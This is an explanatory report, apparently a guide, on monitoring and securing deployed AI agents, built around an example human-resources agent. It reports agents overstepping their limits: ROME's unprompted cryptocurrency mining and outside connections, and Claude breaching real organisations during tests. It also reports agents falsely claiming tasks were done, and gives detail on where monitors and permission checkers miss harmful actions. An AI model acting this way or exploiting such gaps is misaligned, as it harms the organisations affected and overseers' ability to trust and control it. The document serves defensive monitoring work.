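| Gateways | The number of requests and refusals | Refused tool calls rise from two a day to three hundred |
| Tool servers | Software versions and tool descriptions | The email tool's description changes although nobody released a new version |
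| Add-ons | Plug-ins and instruction packages in the harness | An update asks for access to files that the add-on never needed before |
| Network traffic | Destinations and amounts of data | A copy connects to an address that isn't on the approved list |
| Computing spend | Processor time and model charges | Costs double while the number of leave requests stays the same |

For most of these layers, the company can define the correct state in advance and check for deviations, such as a container that doesn't match its approved image. Spending is harder to monitor because someone has to know roughly what a normal day costs. Hourly usage figures from the cloud provider are more useful for this than a monthly invoice.

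A trap for intruders seeking secrets takes unusually little effort to set up. The team can leave a fake payroll key where an intruder would look for one and set an alert for any attempt to use it. No legitimate program needs the key, so false alarms are rare.

Gateways, tool servers and add-ons for agents are newer than the other layers and need closer attention. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, lists AI gateways, agents and workflow tools among the products under attack. A gateway is a valuable target because it may hold the keys to every model and tool behind it, so a company that installs one to monitor its agents has to monitor the gateway too.

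Tool servers have similar problems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. The firm's researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon's cloud business and found ways that flawed AI tools could expose private networks. They did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of the dozens it reported privately were still unrepaired.

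### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

Infrastructure alarms can also catch an agent that misbehaves without any attacker. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of the open-source agent model ROME, describes one such case. They trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. ROME worked in sandboxes, closed environments where it could call tools and run code.

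Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first treated it as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a misconfigured network rule or an intruder. But the violations recurred across different training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

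The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and training traces. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the model was calling tools and running code, and they found in the model's logs that it had started those steps itself. Mining was not part of its tasks or needed to complete them. It diverted computing capacity from training and raised costs. The agent had also opened a connection to an outside address, which could have weakened the developers' control of the server.

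The alarm came from the firewall, not the training curves. Without the firewall's records, the developers would have had little reason to read the traces of those particular episodes, and without the traces they might have kept searching for an intruder. An alert on computing spend might also have worked, but they don't mention one.

The matching timestamps in two separate sets of records are good evidence that the agent was responsible. The developers call the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, which is plausible, but the timestamps can't show why the agent did it. The developers also don't report how much computing time the mining used or in what share of episodes it occurred, so their account doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

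*When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026) describes three security incidents that Anthropic discovered late. Anthropic had kept the traces, but no alarm had prompted anyone to read them. After OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had crossed the intended boundary of a test and compromised a real organisation. The earliest was in April 2026, months before the review.

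### From inventory to retest

Vulnerability scanning looks for weaknesses before they are exploited, whereas a firewall alert reports something that is already happening. The scanning cycle starts with an inventory. For the human-resources agent, the inventory covers the operating system, the harness, the code libraries it depends on, the tool servers and any add-ons. Developers can generate much of this list automatically when they build a container image.

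The scanner compares each name and version on the list with databases of known flaws. Most of these flaws have a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. A new match can appear because the company changed its software or because the catalogue grew. An image with no known flaws on Monday can have a known critical flaw on Tuesday, even if nobody has changed the image. This is a good reason to scan continuously. Much of the scanning takes little work, because the company can compare its stored inventory with each day's new entries without rescanning the machines.

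Scanners can raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Suppliers of Linux often repair an old version of a program without moving to a new release, so a scanner that simply compares version numbers can flag software that has already been fixed. A scanner can also miss a flawed library if a developer copied its code into another program without recording where it came from. Comparing versions finds only flaws that have already been reported. Finding new ones requires examining the code itself, which AI models now do very well.

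After ranking the matches by urgency, the team repairs what it can. This usually means installing an update, though turning off an unused feature sometimes works. With containers, the team builds a new image and restarts every copy of the agent from it, but copies in the middle of long tasks may keep running the old software for hours.

The retest should therefore examine the running copies as well as the stored image. For a serious flaw, a tester can also try a harmless version of the attack and check that the agent still books leave correctly. Most teams treat a finding as closed when the scanner stops reporting it, which is adequate for routine updates but less so when the repair is new code.

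### The 2026 surge

This cycle had to handle far more flaws in 2026. More than 40,000 were published in 2025, according to CyberScoop. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted over 100,000 for the year, more than twice the 2025 total, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Even recent forecasts were far too low. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the whole of 2026, made when the count was already running more than 46% above the original forecast.

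Microsoft's monthly security updates show the same growth. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) listed 219 flaws. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 570 in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) put October's total above 1,400, more than Microsoft had fixed in any earlier full year. Counting methods vary, and The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) gives more than 630 for July, but the upward trend is clear under any of them.

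Microsoft attributes October's volume to language models, and VulnCheck attributes most of the wider surge to AI. Published credits capture only a small part of this, and VulnCheck could link just 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in its report on the first half of the year. Many finders probably use AI without mentioning it. APNIC also points to changes in how organisations report flaws, so some of the increase may come from better record-keeping.

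Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, and Clubic's November article gave about the same share. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%.

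Although the percentage of flaws that attackers use hasn't risen, defenders have more urgent repairs to make because the total has grown. If 495 flaws are 1.4% of the total, researchers published about 35,000 in the first half of the year. At the same rate, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers use. The percentage could still rise, because attackers have had only weeks to work on the flaws published in the autumn.

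### Anthropic's public ledger

Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides unusually detailed figures on the difference. Under the project, which began in April 2026, selected companies and open-source projects use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports findings to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

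| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It compared the 37,966 candidates with only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies these totals. It also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

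KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked this criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it only partly justified. It is fairer to compare repairs with the 5,087 reported flaws than with all the candidates, since maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them. Of the reported flaws, about 12% have a patch by Anthropic's count and 4% by VulnCheck's. KIberblick also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products.

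Even so, the number of unrepaired reports is growing quickly. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed findings in the ledger and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but maintainers had not fixed. By November, the figures were 217 and 4,866, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger therefore gained 2,770 open reports and 15 repairs in about two months. Anthropic's higher count of patches suggests that the ledger misses some repairs, but adding all 412 missing ones would leave most of the gap between open reports and repairs.

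Limited human capacity slows both the companies that find flaws and the projects that must fix them. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its capacity to check findings by hand limits how many it can pass on. Its new service, OSS Scanner, offers projects free periodic scans by Anthropic's strongest models. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. It cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws, according to an article from a Chinese technology outlet, 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026).

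Those verdicts look very different from those of Anthropic's outside firms, which confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings. This is partly because Anthropic's count includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and ones that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because an attacker could rarely reach the affected code. One project's decisions on 34 reports are also weak evidence about the other 679 projects that have received reports.

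AI models can both find flaws and write repairs, but a poor repair may create more work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), the security research team at the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The researchers counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often closed some routes and left others open, or added a check that made the tests pass without removing the cause of the flaw.

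The result from Mierczuk and colleagues shows why passing the existing tests isn't enough to close a serious finding. It isn't a reason to avoid using AI for routine repairs, because they chose hard cases and newer models have since replaced the two they tested.

### The PHP emergency

A flaw can be most dangerous after attackers learn of it and before each user installs the repair. Users of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, faced this risk in October 2026. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP and reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

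Researchers normally report such flaws privately, so that maintainers can prepare a repair before attackers know where to look. In this case, news of the flaw leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This inconvenienced readers but reduced the number of people who could send a site a malicious request.

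PHP's maintainers released the fixes on 21 October. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Every site's operator has to hear about the fix, find each copy of PHP, install the new version and restart the software. Copies inside containers or other companies' products are easy to overlook.

Five days later, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, which showed that working attacks were in circulation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. It is unclear from that week's reports whether quick repairs and temporary restrictions prevented wider exploitation or attackers were slower than people feared.

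If the human-resources agent's staff portal ran on PHP, a company with a good inventory would know within minutes which machines needed the fix. It could close the portal to outside connections until the fix was installed, and ask staff to email their leave requests in the meantime. It should also search its logs back to the date of the leak, because the fix wouldn't remove an intruder who already had access.

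### A growing backlog

Few flaws cause an emergency, and most wait in a queue for repair. In an invented example, a company's scanner finds 100 new flaws a month and its security team can repair 110, so the team slowly clears the older ones. Then the number of new flaws doubles to 200 a month. Better tools help the team repair 140 a month, but the backlog still grows by 60 a month, or 720 in a year.

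The risk from the 720 flaws left open depends on which ones they are. Suppose attackers will eventually use 1.4% of the year's 2,400 new flaws, or about 34. If the team repairs 70% of all flaws in an order unrelated to exploitation, it will leave about ten of those 34 open.

Now suppose the team has a ranking that puts 90% of the flaws attackers will use in the top half of each month's list. The team repairs all 100 flaws in the top half and 40 of the 100 in the bottom half. At the end of the year, about two of the 34 flaws attackers will use are still open (34 × 0.1 × 0.6). The team has made the same number of repairs and the backlog is still 720 flaws, but far fewer of them are ones attackers will use. If the ranking put only 75% of those flaws in the top half, about five would still be open, half as many as without a ranking.

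Many teams instead sort flaws by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates them from 0 to 10. The score measures how much harm a flaw could do and how easily, but not whether attackers are using it. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026) lists two flaws that attackers were already exploiting when Microsoft released its repairs. Both scored 7.8, so a team that first worked through every flaw in the scale's critical range, 9.0 and above, would have left them for later.

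Severity ratings can also be wrong. VulnCheck pointed out in June that Claude had rated flaws as more severe than human reviewers did, as Anthropic had acknowledged. If a model rates too many flaws as critical, the label no longer helps anyone decide which to fix first.

CyberScoop reports that some defenders have therefore turned to lists of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. These lists are reliable but late, since a flaw appears on one only after somebody has used it in an attack. Predictions can give earlier warning of some flaws. Microsoft marks those it considers more likely to be exploited, and in September these included one in Kerberos, which Windows networks use to check identities.

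The company then has to judge how urgent each flaw is from what it knows about its own systems, because no public list contains this information. A flaw in a tool server that accepts connections from the internet is more urgent than the same flaw in a library that the agent's container includes but never runs. A flaw that exposes the personnel database is more urgent than one that exposes the holiday policy.

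Repair work doesn't always grow in step with the number of flaws. One monthly Windows update may fix hundreds, so the surge is easier on most of Microsoft's customers than on the maintainers of curl, who have to read each report separately. A company can update most software automatically and leave its staff to handle the repairs that might break something. It can also remove software it doesn't need, which is the only repair that protects against flaws found in that software later.

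### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

A company can't repair a flaw in software that belongs to another firm. In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, reported that its AI agents had used such flaws to enter Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral ran the test under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws.

According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic through third-party business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages, according to Washington Post reporting recounted in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Cathedral argued that if ordinary business software could expose a company as advanced as Anthropic, every American company should take it as a warning.

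Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human-resources and IT systems, which held business contact details and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached source code, customers' conversations with Claude, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It added that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which the 12-hour figure does not include.

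The two companies disagree about what the test means and how Cathedral conducted it. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic was a few weeks away from its stock-market listing.

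They agree that agents got into sensitive internal systems through a supplier's software, which is the part that matters most for other companies. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), an Anthropic representative says the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Many companies would not respond as well. But "some" leaves open how much the monitoring missed, and how much the agents had already read when the first alert came.

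The Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he concluded that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he said this is difficult for everyone.

Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had repaired it. Other companies can prepare to do the same by working out which outside services they can disconnect and what would stop working if they did. For the human-resources agent, three days without the payroll provider would be a nuisance mid-month but a serious problem just before payday.

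## How is dangerous behaviour told from normal behaviour?

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of what Cathedral's agents did, so something in those requests must have differed from ordinary business traffic. A detector is software that looks for such differences in traces, access logs or network records and raises an alert when something appears dangerous. It can miss a harmful action or flag a harmless one, and adjusting it to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

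Security teams have four main methods for telling dangerous behaviour from normal behaviour: fixed rules, statistical baselines, trained classifiers, and a second AI model that reads the agent's trace. All four work only on what a monitor records, so gaps in coverage lead to missed attacks however good the detector is.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition written in advance. The company with the human-resources agent could set an alert for whenever the agent opens more than three personnel files for one leave request, or emails an address that isn't on the approved list. Such rules need no training data and cost almost nothing to run, and an analyst can tell at once why an alert fired. The limit on files would catch the salary attack when the agent opened the fourth of the forty files.

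The same limit would miss an attack that needed only three files. It would also fire whenever a manager asked the agent to plan a whole team's summer leave. The company can add an exception for that, but it can only write rules and exceptions for situations somebody has thought of.

Rules that match the text of a command also can't distinguish a safe use from a harmful one when the text is identical. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete a program's old build files and build it again. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one workspace it removes only the build folder, while in another it removes the source code and its history.

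Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested broad rules on the work of coding agents. They collected 127 incident patterns, such as data theft and destroyed databases. They then used GPT-4o and Claude 3 to write pairs of agent runs on the same task, one faithful and one that turned harmful at a known step. The final test used 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless ones:

| Detector | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Detections that came in time |
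|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| 23 categories of policy constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |
| A second AI model, GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Text patterns first, the model for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

A detection counted as timely if the first alert came at the harmful step or within the next three steps. Picking a step at random would have scored 24%. The text patterns did no better, because they mostly matched ordinary code before the agent had done anything wrong. The policy constraints flagged harmless runs about as often as harmful ones, so their alerts did not help an analyst tell the two apart.

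This is strong evidence against long lists of general patterns. It is less informative about a narrow rule such as the limit on personnel files, which relies on recorded facts about one agent's job.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Suppose the human-resources agent can also update staff records. Before it changes anyone's bank account, it sends a confirmation link to their contact address. A colleague who finds Lind's computer unlocked asks the agent to change the contact address, then asks it to pay Lind's salary into a different account, and clicks the link that arrives at the new address. The log shows a change of address, a confirmation email and a change of bank account. Lind may request both changes and the agent may make them, but Lind's next salary goes to the colleague.

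The actions are dangerous because of their order and the short time between them. The company can write a rule for this sequence, such as holding any change of bank account for two weeks after a change of contact address. But an agent with 20 tools can make 8,000 different sequences of three calls (20³) and 3.2 million of five, so nobody can examine them all in advance.

The thief's two requests may also have separate traces, because each is its own task. A detector therefore has to group actions by employee as well as by task. It will still flag some people who moved abroad and so changed both details in the same week.

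### Statistical baselines

A baseline is a record of normal behaviour, and a detector can use it to flag behaviour that differs too much. The company could record several weeks of leave requests, noting how many files the agent opens for each one, which tools it uses and in what order, and where it sends email. If the agent almost always opened one or two files per request, a request for which it opened forty would stand out, even if nobody had written a rule about files.

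Baselines can also reveal faults that nobody anticipated. Wang and colleagues describe agents that flood one another with messages, and an agent that keeps delegating its task to new sub-agents until it reaches a limit. Simple counts of messages and delegations would reveal both faults, but not a plan that looks routine and is wrong for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore consider conventional log analysis inadequate for agents.

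More elaborate baselines describe the structure of the work. *TraceAegis* (2025) divides an agent's past activity into stable units and works out the conditions each unit should satisfy. For a leave request, one condition might be that the agent reads the employee's balance before booking leave. The paper attributes its improvement over general-purpose models on its own benchmark to these conditions.

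Unusual behaviour is often harmless. During the annual pay review, an agent may have good reason to open every file in the company. Harmful behaviour can also look normal. If an attack was already under way when the company collected its baseline, the detector will treat it as routine. Someone also has to decide how far behaviour must differ from the baseline to trigger an alert. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for groups of agents, lets its users set this threshold, because a setting that catches more anomalies also produces more false alarms.

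A model update can immediately make a baseline useless. Suppose the old model opened one personnel file for a typical leave request, and the new one also opens the manager's file to check who can approve the leave. This may be harmless, but every request now differs from the baseline, and the team gets many more alerts. It will be tempted to raise the alert threshold just when it knows least about how the agent behaves. The higher threshold could then hide an attack that opens only a few extra files.

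*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, lists rapid change among the main obstacles to monitoring. Workshop participants said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' releases and to make sure they could monitor new features properly.

The company can reduce the problem by keeping a separate baseline for each model version, since the trace already records the version. Before switching, it can run a few thousand old requests through the new version, using copies of the tools that make no real changes. Some models behave differently when observed, so the team should compare the results with the first days of live use. Narrow rules should stay on throughout, since an ordinary leave request doesn't require forty personnel files, whichever model handles it.

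### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a detector with impressive error rates can be useless if harmful actions are rare. Take a large company whose agents perform a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful actions. The table shows a day's work at two false-positive rates, if an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert:

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.01% |
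|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Harmless actions flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.1% | 9% |
| Analyst time | 1,668 hours | 18 hours |

At the higher rate, the company would need about 209 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day, and each would find a real case about once every three weeks. At the lower rate, three analysts could read every alert, and about one alert in eleven would be a real case.

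The false-positive rate matters so much because nearly all the actions are harmless. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would find one more harmful action every ten days. Lowering detection to 90% to get a false-positive rate of 0.001% would cut the work to about three hours a day, but the company would miss one harmful action a day. That might be acceptable for an agent that reads the holiday policy, but not for one that changes bank accounts.

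Buyers also need to know whether a vendor's false-alarm rate is per action or per task. If errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will raise at least one false alarm in about 12% of harmless tasks with 13 actions (1 − 0.99¹³).

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to separate harmful from harmless activity. To train one for the human-resources agent, the company needs many examples of both. It has plenty of ordinary leave requests but probably very few real attacks, so it has to write example attacks or take them from a public dataset.

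A small trained classifier runs quickly and uses little compute. It can catch variations on a known attack, such as a reworded hidden instruction that still leads the agent to open dozens of files. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a trained detector that reviews an agent's run at intervals and halts the agent before the next step if it finds an anomaly.

Classifiers often score well in research but would do poorly in an operations centre. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined several detectors for agents under an attacker's control. One, LR-C, ranked a randomly chosen attacked run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 87.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs contained one, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only one run in a thousand contained an attack,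 about 1 alert in 250 would be real.

A small neural network that reads the steps in order did better: at the 2% rate, nearly one in four of its alerts was real. Its setting was also meant to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught only 68% in the test. Several of the detectors had particular trouble with harmless runs that resemble attacks. The human-resources agent's annual pay review is one such run, so the company should ask whether a vendor's harmless test cases included anything like it.

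Only one detector in the comparison still had more than half its alerts correct at the 2% rate. It used TF-IDF, a simple, old method that weighs words by how often they appear. Because it relies on vocabulary, such a detector may need retraining when the company gives its agent a new tool.

### A second model that reads the trace

The remaining method is to give the trace to another AI model and ask whether the agent is doing something dangerous. This requires a written policy and a usable trace, but no collection of labelled attacks. Unlike methods based on counts and patterns, a model can also take meaning into account. It could recognise that forty salary files have nothing to do with one person's leave, or that someone should phone to check when a new contact address is followed by a new bank account.

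In the test by Felicia and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini was by far the best of the four detectors, and it usually raised the alarm at the exact step where the run turned harmful. It was slower to detect agents that gave themselves extra permissions, with 72% of those detections made in time, compared with 100% for destructive actions.

Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of the model's alerts would be real if 8.1% of runs were harmful, the rate in their larger dataset. Few companies would keep an agent that did harm that often. If one run in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real at the same error rates. Another model, o4-mini, caught fewer harmful runs (88%) but wrongly flagged only 0.9% of harmless ones. At one harmful run in a thousand, about 9% of its alerts would be real, so it might be the better choice for a company with few analysts. Claude Opus 4 cost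 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini and caught slightly fewer harmful runs.

These traces were artificial and tidier than live logs, and newer models may do better. A second model can also be too easily persuaded by what an agent reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied cases in which an agent announces that it has finished a task when it has not. For example, the human-resources agent might tell Lind that the leave is booked after the booking has failed. The study tried five models as judges with five kinds of prompt, and none scored above 65% on the ranking measure described above. Simple word-frequency classifiers scored 83% on the same tasks. For something as important as a salary payment, the study recommends checking the agent's account against the state of the system, which in Lind's case means looking in the leave calendar.

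Models used to review activity tend to mistake odd details for signs of an attack. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models that correctly identified an attack usually explained it well, but they also flagged a lot of harmless activity. They seemed to react to unusual names and large volumes of activity, both of which are common in a busy company.

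### What the second model should read

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model approves or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain injected instructions.

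A checker that doesn't read tool results could still stop the human-resources agent from emailing forty salary records, because Lind had asked only for leave. But if the agent booked leave under the wrong staff number, the checker might be unable to determine whether the number came from the database or the model had made it up. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that Qwen Code's checker doesn't read tool results either, whereas the one for OpenAI's Codex reads shortened versions of them and can look things up.

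Anthropic's checker works in two stages. A quick first pass gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower pass reconsiders only what the first one flagged. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
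| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removed about 95% of the false alarms but also let through some actions that the first had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A false-positive rate of 0.4% would still produce 4,000 false alarms in a million actions. At ten minutes each, analysts would need 667 hours to read them all. This rate is workable in auto mode because a blocked agent usually finds another route without help, so most false alarms lead only to a retry. A company can therefore use a more sensitive detector to block actions automatically than to alert people, provided the agent can recover.

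Results also depend heavily on the test. In *Measuring the permission gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as to cancel a job without making clear which one. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* It missed some because it allows file edits within a project without sending them to the checker. But the checker also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it reviewed. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose requests where permission was hardest to judge. Anthropic has since changed the checker. A company whose staff give their agents vague instructions can expect results between those of the two tests.

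Better evidence can help more than a stricter checker. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's workspace, records what changes, and gives a model a short report before deciding whether to keep the result. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed files, each paired with a harmless twin that used the same request and command:

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
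|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could only treat everything as more suspicious. The typical check took about 3.2 seconds, and the model cost about two cents a task. Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to hide harm inside tools, which suits their method. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 19.7% without any approval to 6.7%.

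The human-resources agent can't test an email this way, because nobody can unsend it. Instead, the harness could hold the message in an outbox and give the second model its exact text, recipient and attachments.

Some second models check an agent's actions only after they happen. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues to work. This avoids delays, but a harmful action may be complete before the alert arrives. An alert includes at most a general category of concern, without a transcript, so customers need their own traces to investigate.

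### The limits of human review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on whether a person's judgement is a safe alternative to an imperfect detector. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command.

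Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People may be more careful with their own files. But the setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, and the decline fits Anthropic's figures from everyday use, where users approve 97% of individual permission requests. However, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts.

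Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap.

Unlike the testers, security analysts are trained to look for danger, but long runs of false alarms may make them less attentive too. This is another reason for the company to require human approval for only a few actions, such as changes of bank account.

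### Triage and sampling

Triage means sorting alerts by urgency before anyone investigates them. Software can group the forty alerts from one salary attack into a single case, attach the relevant trace, and close alerts that are almost certainly harmless. Grouping saves time safely because it discards nothing. Automatic closing saves much more time, but it can close an alert about a real attack.

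The detector with the 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 alerts a day. If an AI model closes 95% of the false alerts and mistakenly closes 5% of the real ones, analysts have about 510 alerts left to read each day, which takes 85 hours instead of 1,668. But the model also closes one real case every two days, and anybody is unlikely to look at a case again once the model has closed it.

Random checks of the closed alerts would take a long time to reveal this. If an analyst read 100 of the roughly 9,500 alerts closed each day, the sample would contain a real case about once every six months. The team can learn more by regularly sending known attacks through the system and counting how many of the resulting alerts it closes.

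When a company has too many traces to read, a random sample can easily miss an attack. Guided sampling uses a detector that takes little compute to choose which traces to examine closely. OpenAI has described one such system, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most useful for evaluating a model's safety.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, word-frequency classifiers helped reviewers find four to eight times as many falsely reported successes as the best AI judge did, for the same amount of human reading. The classifiers were also about 3,300 times faster. A company could run one on every trace and reserve the more expensive AI judge for the most suspicious traces.

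A simple first stage can also make a good second stage less effective. In the StepShield test, GPT-4.1-mini alone wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless runs, but the combined system wrongly flagged 44.4%, because the text patterns decided many cases before the model could review them. Guided sampling also favours dangers that resemble earlier ones. The company should therefore still read some randomly chosen traces, since a new kind of attack on the human-resources agent may get a low score from all of the company's detectors.

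## How are agents themselves tested, and how long does a result stay valid?

A company's testers can attack a copy of its agent, as with the payroll email in the first section, before a new kind of attack reaches the live one. Security teams call this red teaming.

Testers can't rely on a vulnerability scanner to find an agent's weaknesses, because a weakness may lie in how the model interprets a sentence, and lists of known flaws don't cover that. Since the same malicious email can fail once and succeed the next time, testers have to try each attack many times and report how often it works. That rate applies only to the attacks they tried and the agent's configuration at the time.

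### The hijacking tests of January 2025

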